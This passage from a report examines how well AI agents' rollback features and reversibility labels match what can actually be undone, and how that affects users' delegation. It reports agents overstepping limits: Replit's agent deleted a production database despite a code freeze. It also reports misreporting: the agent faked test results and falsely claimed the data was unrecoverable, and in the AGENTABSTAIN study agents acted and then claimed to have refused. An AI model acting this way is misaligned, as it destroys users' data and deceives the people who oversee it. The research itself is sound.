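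Participants then answered questions about 20 situations. In one, an imaginary user called Brian puts two items in an online shopping cart, then closes and reopens the browser. Participants said whether the items would still be there if he had shopped in standard mode, and then if he had shopped in private mode. Asking about both modes let the researchers separate mistakes about private browsing from mistakes about browsers in general.

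Only two of the 12 real explanations led to more correct answers overall than the empty text. Both came from desktop Chrome, one current at the time and one that Google had just replaced. Whichever explanation they read, many participants wrongly believed that private browsing would hide their location, remove ads or protect them from viruses. Science News' *Private web browsing doesn’t mean no one is watching* reports that about a quarter thought it hid their IP address, a number that can reveal roughly where a device is.

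Both Chrome explanations warned people that their employer, their internet provider and the websites they visited could still see their activity. Brave's desktop explanation gave the same warning and Firefox's gave most of it, but neither of these two did measurably better than the empty text. Firefox's also advertised "tracking protection", a phrase that Wu, Gupta and colleagues think adds to the confusion. Stating a limit may therefore not be enough, especially next to a reassuring promise, which is where several agent makers put theirs. With only about 35 people per explanation, though, the study could have missed modest improvements.

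This study is the best available model for research on rollback because it measured whether people's beliefs were correct. Researchers could show participants the developer's seven steps, give each group a different label or explanation, and ask about each step separately, such as whether the email is still in the customer's inbox after the rewind.

The results transfer less well. The study compared explanations of a feature that all participants heard called "private browsing mode", so it can't show how much the name matters. Wu, Gupta and colleagues also told participants to read the text, which people often skip in real life, so explanations may have even less effect outside a study.

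Private browsing and checkpoints also differ in how easily users discover their mistakes. Someone who browses privately at work sees no sign that the employer has a record, while someone who restores a checkpoint can open the file and look. People therefore probably learn what rollback does to files they care about. It is harder for them to discover that the customer still has the email, because it disappears from the chat and they can't see the customer's inbox.

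### What drivers expect from "Autopilot"

Teoh (2020) studied names more directly in *What's in a name?*, using a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018. The survey covered five car systems that help with steering and speed but need a driver to supervise them. Interviewers gave only the name of each system, not the make of car, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*. Each driver answered questions about two names chosen at random.

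In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American nonprofit, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other four system names, according to the institute's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*. More people also thought it would be safe to read or text with Autopilot than with the other systems, and 6% thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the others.

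The figure for Cadillac's "Super Cruise" was 27%, InsideEVs' *IIHS* reported, although Digital Trends noted that the system let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019) reported that Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". So people expected Autopilot to allow the most hands-free driving, even though its manual ruled this out and Super Cruise allowed it.

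Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary opinion poll, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because Autopilot was already famous in 2018. Some respondents must have recognised it as Tesla's and answered from news stories or videos of people driving hands-free. A survey with invented names would have avoided this.

Tesla objected that the survey didn't represent the perceptions of Tesla owners. The same objection applies to agents, because people who use a rewind button every day know more about it than its name. The name probably matters most before people have tried the button, or for kinds of action they have never tried to reverse.

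The survey also suggests that renaming a feature has a limited effect on what users expect. A third of the drivers asked about "ProPilot Assist" thought hands-free driving would be safe, even though the word "assist" implies that the driver is still in charge. If the same holds for agents, replacing "rewind" with "restore files" would help some users, but many would still misunderstand what the feature can reverse.

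### Labels that mark what can't be undone

TaskVM, the interface that Yang and colleagues compared with an ordinary chat, marks each of the agent's actions as reversible, compensatable (their word for compensable) or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore and which effects would remain, and it locks irreversible items. Yang and colleagues write that "a checkpoint is not time travel", and they wanted to avoid suggesting that everything can be reversed.

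On average, the 37 participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat. They rated their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with the chat. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded runs, with the same errors at the same moments, so the difference in ratings didn't come from a better agent. For recovery, 22 participants rated TaskVM higher and 13 rated the chat higher.

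These ratings measure participants' confidence, not the accuracy of their beliefs. The recovery rating combines four statements about whether participants could influence the agent, knew how to stop or redirect it, could correct it, and felt in control overall. None of the statements is about what a rollback would reverse. A participant who wrongly believed that TaskVM could recall a sent message might therefore give higher ratings than one who had learned that it couldn't. An interface that marked every action as reversible might also have scored just as well.

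Participants also didn't intervene more successfully when they felt more in control. With each interface, 12 of 35 scored attempts had succeeded at the point where participants had to step in, and 18 of 35 had succeeded by the end of the task. No participant succeeded with both interfaces, which would be very unlikely by chance and may come from how the study assigned or scored the tasks.

Even the rise in confidence may have little to do with the labels. TaskVM also let participants edit the agent's goals, showed the current state of each application and had a visible rollback control. The chat offered none of these in the same form. Eleven participants used TaskVM's rollback control, 17 times in total, while two rolled back a total of four times with the chat. Thirteen of the 17 rollbacks came in tasks where nobody had asked for an undo.

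Yang and colleagues write that TaskVM moves users toward "calibrated expectations" about what they can reverse. Their design might do that, but the study didn't measure it.

TaskVM's rollback was also less dependable in automated tests with a live model than the ratings might suggest, restoring the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. The two agents without TaskVM failed to do so in all eight of their trials because they had no restore command. Neither TaskVM nor the other agents passed any of the three tasks built around irreversible actions. A pass required every check in the task to succeed, so these failures don't necessarily mean that TaskVM mislabelled anything.

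Even people who think carefully about labels find them hard to apply consistently. Yang and colleagues' example of a compensatable action is a mistaken notification, which a cancellation message can follow, but in their user study the message about the weekly meeting counts as irreversible. Both labels are reasonable, but a user who reads "irreversible" may give up without considering the correction that "compensatable" might suggest.

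### Where more exact labels would come from

An exact label for the developer's run might read: "Restores one file. Does not restore a deleted folder, a pushed branch, a database table, a deleted price list, an email or a payment." To produce this label, the harness would need information about what each tool changes. Tool makers already supply some of this information through MCP's hints, including those that mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. The standard includes a warning that harness makers should not rely on hints from a source they don't trust.

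Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with the classes in their own catalogue. They translated the hints as follows:

- A read-only tool has no effect.
- Any other tool that reaches outside systems is irreversible.
- A destructive tool that doesn't reach outside is hard to recover from.
- Everything else is restorable.

Of the 536 tools, 481 had usable hints. The hints and the catalogue agreed on 363 of these and differed on 118. The hints put 85 of those 118 in a class that is harder to reverse than the catalogue's, and 33 in an easier one.

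Most of the agreement is on read-only tools, which leave nothing to undo. Of the 178 tools that the catalogue describes as changing something, the hints gave the same class for only 83. The mismatches include all 13 compensable tools, a class for which MCP has no hint. If a harness asked users to approve any change that wasn't restorable, relying on the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the catalogue, and require it for 41 that don't.

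These figures count disagreements, not errors in the hints. The catalogue's labels are drafts, and Sufi's own review changed about half of the ones it rated. If neither the tool makers nor two researchers who specialise in the question can label tools reliably, a harness that generated its rewind label automatically would sometimes be wrong too. A wrong but specific list could do more harm than a vague label, because users have more reason to believe it.

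Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often a harness would interrupt people if it used their classes to decide when to ask for approval. They took 2,158 recorded benchmark runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, and counted how often it would have paused to ask. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the harness would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run and once for every four or five tool calls. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without the harness asking for approval.

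A much cruder rule, requiring confirmation before any action that changes something, would have produced 1,895 confirmation requests. Waghmare and Sufi had expected their gate to produce fewer, but it didn't, probably because few changes count as restorable. A gate that lets only those changes through stops nearly everything the cruder rule stops.

The gate did better at catching attacks, in which somebody plants instructions for the agent in a web page or message. In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that did what the attacker wanted. Their gate would have prompted the user about all 29 actions, and the crude rule about 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible information leak. A rule that prompted the user only about the most severe actions would have interrupted people far less, 1,087 times, but would have caught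 only nine of the 29.

So finer classes wouldn't have spared users many prompts. They could still make prompts more informative, for example by replacing "Allow this action?" with "This email can't be recalled. Send it?" The replay couldn't test that because no one read the prompts it counted.

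## When the agent is wrong about whether its action can be undone

After an agent deletes the wrong thing, the user may ask it whether the deletion can be undone. The agent can answer even if it has no information about the backups. In the best-known case, from July 2025, Replit's agent told a user that his deleted database could not be recovered, but he then recovered it.

### Lemkin's database

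In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out "vibe coding", which means describing an app in plain language and letting an agent write it. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's production database even though he had ordered a code freeze, a ban on changes, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a repost of an article from The Register. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies.

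Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces. A later article on SaaStr's site says the agent's false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would challenge the agent's claim if it happened again.

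Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's replies. In one, it confirmed that it had run `npm run db:push`, a command that changes a database's structure, without permission. In others, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. The agent wrote these replies after the deletion, in answer to Lemkin's questions, so they aren't a log of what it did. People often say they panicked when they apologise, and a language model can imitate this, so the agent's statement is poor evidence of the cause. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't check what led to the claim about rollback.

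On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He also wrote that Replit had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project. He said the agent had lacked access to "the proper internal docs" and that Replit would now force it to search them. SFist (2025) reported within days that Replit attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", meaning false information that a model presents as fact. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis gave the same explanation in an email quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, and said that Replit had fixed the problem by making the agent search the documentation.

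News reports disagree about how the data was recovered. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist reports that Replit restored it from a backup. Lemkin and Purvis were closer to the events, and their accounts are consistent with each other. Lemkin said he used the rollback, and Purvis credited checkpoints.

The missing internal documents can't fully explain the agent's mistake. According to The Stack, Replit had already written in its public quick-start guide that a rollback reverts "any database changes". Lemkin could have found the right answer there, and so could an agent that searched the web.

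Lemkin called the agent's claim about rollback a lie. That would mean the agent had the right information and gave him the wrong answer anyway, and nothing published shows this. A simpler explanation is that the agent lacked this information. But that fits less well with Lemkin's account that the same agent had spent the previous days covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports.

The false claim also spread to news coverage. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the operation, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still described the deletion as having happened "without warning or rollback".

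### What Replit changed

Until then, Replit apps had used a single database for both testing and live customers. Lemkin had never imagined that testing and live use would share a database, according to SaaStr. Replit responded by giving each app separate development and production databases, at first in beta. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can no longer modify the production database and reads a copy of it instead.

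An agent's mistake can still reach live data if a person lets it through. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user publishes the app. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the column's data.

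The correct answer to Lemkin's question has also changed, because Replit's rollback no longer restores databases by default. An agent would now be right to say that rollback doesn't restore a production database, but still wrong to say the data is lost. An agent that had learned the 2025 guide would wrongly promise that rollback could restore the database.

### Why the agent may not know

The "restorable" label that Waghmare and Sufi give some tools holds only where somebody has set up backups and recovery commands, so an agent can't tell from the command alone whether its action can be undone. It may also have no way to check whether backups exist. For example, an agent working with a customer's access couldn't have seen Railway's disaster backups.

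A model that lacks information about a product can still write a fluent answer based on what is usually true. Deleting database tables is usually permanent unless somebody made a backup, so "impossible" was a reasonable guess, but it was wrong for Lemkin's database. That the agent was guessing this way is an inference, since nobody has published a record of how it arrived at its answer.

The question "Can this be undone?" is also ambiguous, because it may mean undone by the agent, by the user or by the company that runs the service. An agent with no restore command may correctly write that it can't restore a file, and the user may take this to mean that nobody can. When alexeyondata lost his course database, neither he nor his agent could open the surviving snapshot, but AWS staff could.

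After attempting a repair, the agent may also report success without checking the result. A command can finish without an error message and still restore nothing. Li's agents usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action, so a confident closing message is weak evidence of what happened outside the conversation. Checking the restored item directly is safer, and TaskVM made this easier by showing the current state of each application.

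Replit's remedy, making the agent search the documentation, should prevent mistakes like the one Lemkin encountered, but only to the extent that the documentation is accurate. An agent that relied on Railway's warning about wiped volumes would have told PocketOS's founder that his data was gone, even though it was recoverable.

### False pessimism and false assurance

Lemkin's agent wrongly said that his data could not be recovered. A user who believes such a claim may stop trying to recover the data. Lemkin ignored the agent and had his data back within about a day, but many services keep deleted data for only a limited time. Replit, for instance, permanently deletes a removed production database after seven days, so a user who believed the agent and waited longer than that could no longer recover it.

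An agent's apology can make a loss sound final even when it only accepts blame and gives no information about recovery. In November 2026, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who had asked it to renumber some pages. "I deleted your files through my own carelessness," the agent wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The files were recovered from Dropbox, which had kept copies.

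False assurance is the opposite mistake, in which an agent says an action can be undone, or has been undone, when that isn't true. Before the action, this can lead users to approve something they would otherwise have refused. Afterwards, it can keep them from looking for a backup while one still exists.

No public incident seems to be a clear case in which an agent promised that an action was reversible, the user went ahead because of that promise, and the data turned out to be unrecoverable. Two incidents come close:

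- Replit's agent replied to Lemkin that it had assumed the database command would be safe, according to Analytics India Magazine. But it gave this explanation afterwards, and Lemkin had not approved the command because of it.
- In August 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 made an error during a routine backup. While trying to undo it, the agent mistook the user's home directory for its own temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Here the agent treated a destructive command as a harmless clean-up, but the report describes no promise to the user.

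Clear cases may exist that nobody has published. People who lose data write about the data, and they may not mention that the agent had reassured them earlier. Lemkin's story was easy to tell because the rollback showed so plainly that the agent was wrong.

Agents sometimes admit the damage they cause. In September 2026, InternetUA described a developer named Craig who had asked Claude Code to test repairs on a copy of his files. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that pointed to his working files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed those pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in less than two minutes. It then wrote to him, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something" (translated from Ukrainian).

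In Craig's case, the deletion destroyed the file contents and history that Git stored, but Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names. An agent or person who checked only that list might have wrongly concluded that the files were recoverable.

### A model critic and a table of rules

Two experiments from 2026 bear on how well models handle irreversible actions, although neither compared a model's answers with what could really be undone.

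*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that stops an agent's action unless the gate can find a way to reverse it. The paper compares the gate with a critic, a second language model that reviews each change before the agent makes it and labels it reversible or irreversible. The critic was GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

POLAR uses no language model for its verdict. A person writes a table in advance that lists, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how completely. When the agent proposes one or more changes, POLAR looks up a reversing step for each, working backwards from the last. Every step gets a score, φ:

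- A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores up to 1, depending on how confident the table's author is.
- A step that only compensates scores less, according to what is lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- A change that has an irreversible effect scores 0.

The whole plan, π, then gets the score of its weakest step, u:

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π

POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. In the experiments, plans that relied on the costlier kind of compensation scored 0.81 and just passed. A plan with ten steps that can be exactly reversed and one that can't be reversed scores 0.

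Kang and colleagues ran both systems on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Six small and medium-sized models acted as the agent, and each tried 50 tasks three times in each setting. The table shows how many of the six models got a higher average reward with each system. The reward reflects how well the agent did the task.

| Setting | Higher with POLAR | Higher with the critic |
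|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 0 |
| Retail | 1 | 5 |
| Telecoms | 1 | 5 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the margin of error. Neither system reliably improved on having no gate. POLAR raised the average reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting, and the critic did so in nine. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did best without a gate in all three settings.

POLAR's benefit in the airline tests may have come simply from refusing more often, so the result doesn't prove that a table of rules judges reversibility better than a language model does. Kang and colleagues also tested a stripped-down POLAR that blocked nearly every change to airline bookings, and it raised one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers can be entitled to request. A critic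 or a gate can correctly classify such an action as irreversible and still lower the score by blocking it.

So the experiment measures whether blocking actions based on their reversibility helps an agent do its job, but it gives little evidence of how often the critic's labels were right. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of which blocked actions would have done harm. They also call POLAR's reversing steps a hypothesis, since the gate never runs them to see whether they work.

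### Acting first and refusing afterwards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, studied agents that take an action and then write as though they had refused, which is closer to false assurance. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs in a single detail that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing instruction or two contradictory records, and the agent should refuse or ask a question.

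The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran each task once per model. About half the tasks involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest were only requests for information. For tasks that involved a change, a program checked the log to see whether the agent had taken the critical action. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the agent's final message amounted to a refusal or a question.

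The tasks in which the agent should have held back ended in four ways:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and explained or asked | 59.9% |
| The agent went ahead and didn't refuse | 19.7% |
| The agent held back but didn't explain or ask | 17.8% |
| The agent acted, then wrote as though it had refused | 2.6% |

The last row covers 115 runs, 98 of them on tasks that involved changing something. The behavior in that row was much more common in some models than in others. GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of its runs on tasks that involved changing something, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. OpenAI's models made up about a third of those tested and produced 59 of the 115 cases.

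A user who reads that the agent refused has no reason to look for an undo button. If the agent has in fact sent a payment or cancelled a booking, the time to reverse it may run out before the user finds out. Liu and colleagues call this outcome the most dangerous of the four for a similar reason: the action is irreversible, and the agent falsely appears to have held back.

The figure may overstate how many messages were plainly false. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then objected that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A message that admitted the cancellation and declined to continue would leave the customer without a flight but wouldn't mislead them. The published percentages don't separate such messages from outright denials.

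These results are about how agents reported their actions. Liu and colleagues didn't ask the agents whether those actions could be undone, so an agent that wrongly reported that it had refused may or may not have had the right information about reversibility.

The same study also found that, before acting, the agents were no more cautious in tasks that would change something than in tasks that only asked for information. GPT-5.4 classed 63.0% of their replies as refusals in the first kind of task and 62.0% in the second. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the warning sign appeared partway through, the agent had received the warning sign and carried on.

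The models may still be able to tell a permanent action from a reversible one when asked, but not check during a task. Testing that would require asking each agent, just before it acts, whether the action can be undone and who could undo it, and then trying the recovery. The models in both studies are also at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better.

### Asking about the seven steps

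The developer who retired the wrong plan would get better answers by asking the agent before pressing rewind, while the conversation still lists all seven actions. The agent can check some things, such as whether Git was tracking the templates folder or whether the cloud storage keeps old versions of the price list. It can't look up whether the customer has read the email, and it may not be able to see a backup that only the storage company can open.

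If the developer waits until after the rewind to ask whether anything still needs fixing, the agent may reply that it hasn't sent anything or paid anyone. That reply would be false, even though it would match everything left in the conversation.

Whenever the developer asks the agent whether an action can be undone, they should also ask what the answer is based on. The developer can check a command's output or a page of current documentation, but an answer based on neither may be a guess. If the agent writes that the price list can't be recovered, the developer should still contact the storage company that day, in case a retention period is running.

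## How overestimating reversibility can lead to riskier delegation

Someone who overestimates what a rollback restores may give an agent work that they would otherwise have done themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. The user believes that a rollback can recover more than it can.
2. The expected cost of a mistake therefore looks smaller than it is.
3. The user gives the agent wider access or checks its work less.
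4. The agent makes a mistake outside the recovery boundary, and the rollback doesn't reverse it.

The evidence for step 1, covered in earlier sections, is fairly good for files and circumstantial for messages and databases. Those sections also described many mistakes of the kind in step 4. Much less is known about steps 2 and 3.

### When delegation pays

A simple model shows how much the belief can matter. On average, it is worth delegating a task when

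b > p × L × (1 − r)

Here b is the benefit of delegating, such as the value of the time saved, and p is the chance of a serious error. L is the loss from that error if nobody could reverse any of it, and r is the share of that loss the user believes they could recover.

Suppose, for illustration, that delegating a job is worth $20 to the user and carries a 2% chance of a $5,000 error. Without any recovery, the expected loss is $100. A user who believes that rewind would recover 95% of the loss expects to lose only $5, and so to gain $15 overall by delegating. If rewind actually recovers 40%, the expected loss is $60, and the user loses $40 on average each time. Delegating this job is worthwhile on average only if rewind recovers more than 80% of the loss.

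A user could make an error this large by counting actions instead of losses. Suppose the agent makes 95 edits to files that the checkpoint covers and sends five emails to customers. Repairing the files by hand would cost $2,000, and the emails could lose the company $3,000 of business. Rewind would reverse 95% of the agent's actions but avoid only 40% of the potential loss.

Overestimating r can also lead users to skip worthwhile reviews. Suppose that reviewing the agent's actions costs $5 of the user's time and prevents four out of five serious errors. A user who believes that r is 0.95 expects the review to prevent only $4 in losses, so they skip it. If r is actually 0.4, the review would prevent $48 in losses. Delegating would then gain $3 on average with the review and lose $40 without it.

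The harm comes from believing that rewind recovers 95% of the loss when it recovers only 40%, not from undo itself. If rewind did recover 95%, delegating the job would gain $15, and a user who refused would miss out on that. Some overestimates are also harmless. A user who believes the figure is 95% when it is 85% is still right to delegate. And if the worst error would cost only $500, the expected loss is at most $10, so the job is worth delegating even if nothing can be recovered.

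### Careless or mistaken

Some researchers worry that good undo features could make even users who understand them careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users would have less reason to monitor their agents if rollbacks were readily available, because the cost would fall on whoever operates the rollback service. Economists call this moral hazard. The paper suggests treating rollback like insurance, so that users pay a premium or a share of each loss.

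Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply the argument mainly to developers. Constant requests for confirmation wear users out, so a developer with easy automatic recovery might let the agent guess more often and clean up afterwards. They compare this to risk compensation, the theory that people with seat belts or better brakes take more risks. They note that the theory is still debated in safety engineering and that nobody has measured the effect in agents.

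The four-step argument is about a different problem, which the insurance remedy of charging users part of each loss wouldn't solve. That charge gives users a reason to be careful only if they expect losses. A user who puts r at 0.95 may already be bearing the whole loss without knowing it.

One of Bhatia and Neuman's suggestions does come close to the four steps. They argue that when software makes the reversible parts of a job very easy to undo, people treat the irreversible parts differently. In their example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a rental flat, and the user forfeits it if the application fails. Software could retry the application, but retrying wouldn't return the deposit. A user who had seen many harmless retries might stop thinking about the deposit, though they didn't test this.

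### Whether reversibility affects what people delegate

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer agents' permission requests, then surveyed 115 more. They concluded that people consider what could go wrong and whether anyone could undo it when deciding how to respond. One interviewee, who is wary of letting agents delete things, relies on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable.

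Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 69.2% were less likely to grant a request to delete files. These answers fit the model, but they don't show that reversibility was the reason. An isolated environment also limits how much damage an agent can do, so respondents may have been thinking about the size of the loss (L) rather than how much of it they could recover (r).

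*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 34 (19%) mentioned, without prompting, limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes, for example with rollback, checkpoints or sandboxes. Far more (66%) wanted agents to be more reliable.

Another result from the same survey makes this connection look weaker. Ninety developers also answered a question about what one thing they would fix or add. They mentioned limits on what the agent may do, and visibility into what it does, more often when asked about autonomy, but they mentioned reversibility about equally often in both answers (13% and 9%). Developers may want reversibility in general, with no special link to how much they delegate.

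Only one of these studies recorded what people did, and it found no sign of the effect. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 students 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Fifty of them could use an AI assistant that could do the tasks for them. The researchers expected these students to use it less for riskier operations such as deletion. The students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, about the same as for read-only tasks, and 0.25 per update task. The differences between operations could easily be due to chance.

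However, this was a poor test of the argument. Students were following instructions to delete particular items in an application built for the experiment, so a correct deletion did no harm. Counting messages also can't show whether students took more care over the risky ones. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

Both studies found that delegation depends heavily on the person. In Dizon and colleagues' experiment, differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Developers gave only slightly more autonomy for testing than for security work. If people worked out the expected loss for each task, their choices would probably vary more from task to task.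 Some of the differences between people could still come from different beliefs about undo, which neither study measured.

There is better evidence that people act on beliefs about p, the chance of an error, than on beliefs about r. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were more likely to hand decisions over to it. Beliefs about r probably work the same way, but this is an inference. TaskVM, an interface with a rollback control, raised users' trust, but the study of it didn't measure whether they delegated more.

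### Older research on costly mistakes

One of the original purposes of undo was to make people bolder. *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design* describes an early text-processing system whose designers added an undo key because they worried that fear of an unrecoverable error made users "overly timid and cautious". Kiro's makers had a similar aim when they encouraged developers to experiment with new libraries.

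Conversely, people seem to think ahead more when mistakes are harder to fix. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) ran three experiments in which they made an interface harder to use by varying the lockout time (the delay before a person can act again) or the difficulty of recovering from an error. With the easier interface, people tended to try something and react to what appeared on the screen, whereas with the harder one they planned more before acting.

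This is the best experimental support for step 3, but it comes from problem-solving tasks in which people felt how much effort each move took, so their beliefs about it were probably accurate. A developer who rewinds file edits every day also learns, correctly, that mistakes in files are easy to fix. The argument assumes that the developer brings the same relaxed habits to emails and databases, where mistakes are harder to fix. That is plausible, but these experiments can't show it.

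### Looking for all four steps in one case

One Cursor user's forum post comes closest to showing that overestimating reversibility leads to riskier delegation. The user relied on checkpoints instead of Git, then lost application code that the agent had moved. But the post doesn't show that they would have supervised the agent more closely if they had known the limits of checkpoints.

The best-known incidents are weaker examples of overestimated reversibility leading to riskier delegation. PocketOS's founder overestimated his protection, but he never chose to give the agent the power to delete his database. Lemkin had ordered his agent not to make any changes.

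### How much people learn from losses

Some users who overestimate undo realize their mistake the first time it fails. After losing his course database, for example, alexeyondata stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

But a user may not learn this for a long time. In the worked example, 98% of jobs go well, so a user who delegates 30 of them has about a 55% chance of seeing no serious error and gaining $600. Over 100 jobs, the average user gains $2,000 and loses $6,000, but many users would stay ahead for months.

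In real coding sessions, too, people can repair most of the agent's mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of these, 90.5% took up effort or reduced trust but did not irreversibly damage a system. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model graded the severity and matched the experts' grade only 64% of the time. The study also missed any damage that nobody mentioned in the chat. Even so, a developer who learns from experience will mostly learn about repairable mistakes.

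Experiencing a failure doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues also asked their 73 participants how serious each failure was and whether they would delegate again after it. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and they were almost 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. The participant who had used Git to discard all of an agent's changes called that failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

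Mittal and colleagues connect this with research on risky choices, which finds that people give more weight to a risk they read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If most failures are repairable, people may learn from experience that failures in general do little harm. That lesson would be roughly right for files, but it could leave people badly prepared for a mistaken payment.

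There are other explanations. All 73 participants still used agents often, so the study left out anyone who had given up after a serious failure. People who are happy to delegate also delegate more, so they run into more failures. The study also had no questions about rollback.

Participants were least willing to delegate again after reading about an agent that bypassed security controls, a failure few of them had experienced. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced it were more likely to suggest better instructions or more checking by hand. Better instructions may keep the agent from repeating the error, but they don't reduce the damage it could do.

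People may also learn slowly from the evidence they do get. In the belief-updating study, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. Those beliefs were about the AI's accuracy, and nobody has measured how quickly people revise their beliefs about undo. In the worked example, though, a user who should lower r from 0.95 to 0.4 but goes only halfway would still stop delegating the job, because they would end up at about 0.68, below the 0.8 threshold. The bigger problem is that they may wait a long time before anything prompts them to reconsider.

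### Approval prompts for emails and payments

Step 3 may also fail because people keep control of the actions that a rollback can't reverse. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to approve emails before the agent sent them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations. Respondents were happy for AI to do much of a task but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

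This caution can last even as people grow more comfortable with delegating. In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 10 people used an agent to organise a seminar series over two days. They became more comfortable handing work over, but still wanted control when something unusual came up. The speakers were simulated and no real emails went out, so participants might have been more cautious if they had been contacting real people.

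Overestimating what rewind can undo does more harm when people don't check actions such as emails and payments before approving them. Many developers keep approval prompts on but don't read them closely. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The most common type, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside APIs or connected tools. This includes harmless requests such as reading a web page, but also access to services where a rollback has no effect.

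Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy for some kind of work was associated with more approvals without close review. There was no association between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

### Convenience as the simpler explanation

People may give agents wide permissions simply because permission prompts are tiresome. A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Two interviewees described time pressure, and neither mentioned undo. One complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. The other, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they would read nothing and just test the result.

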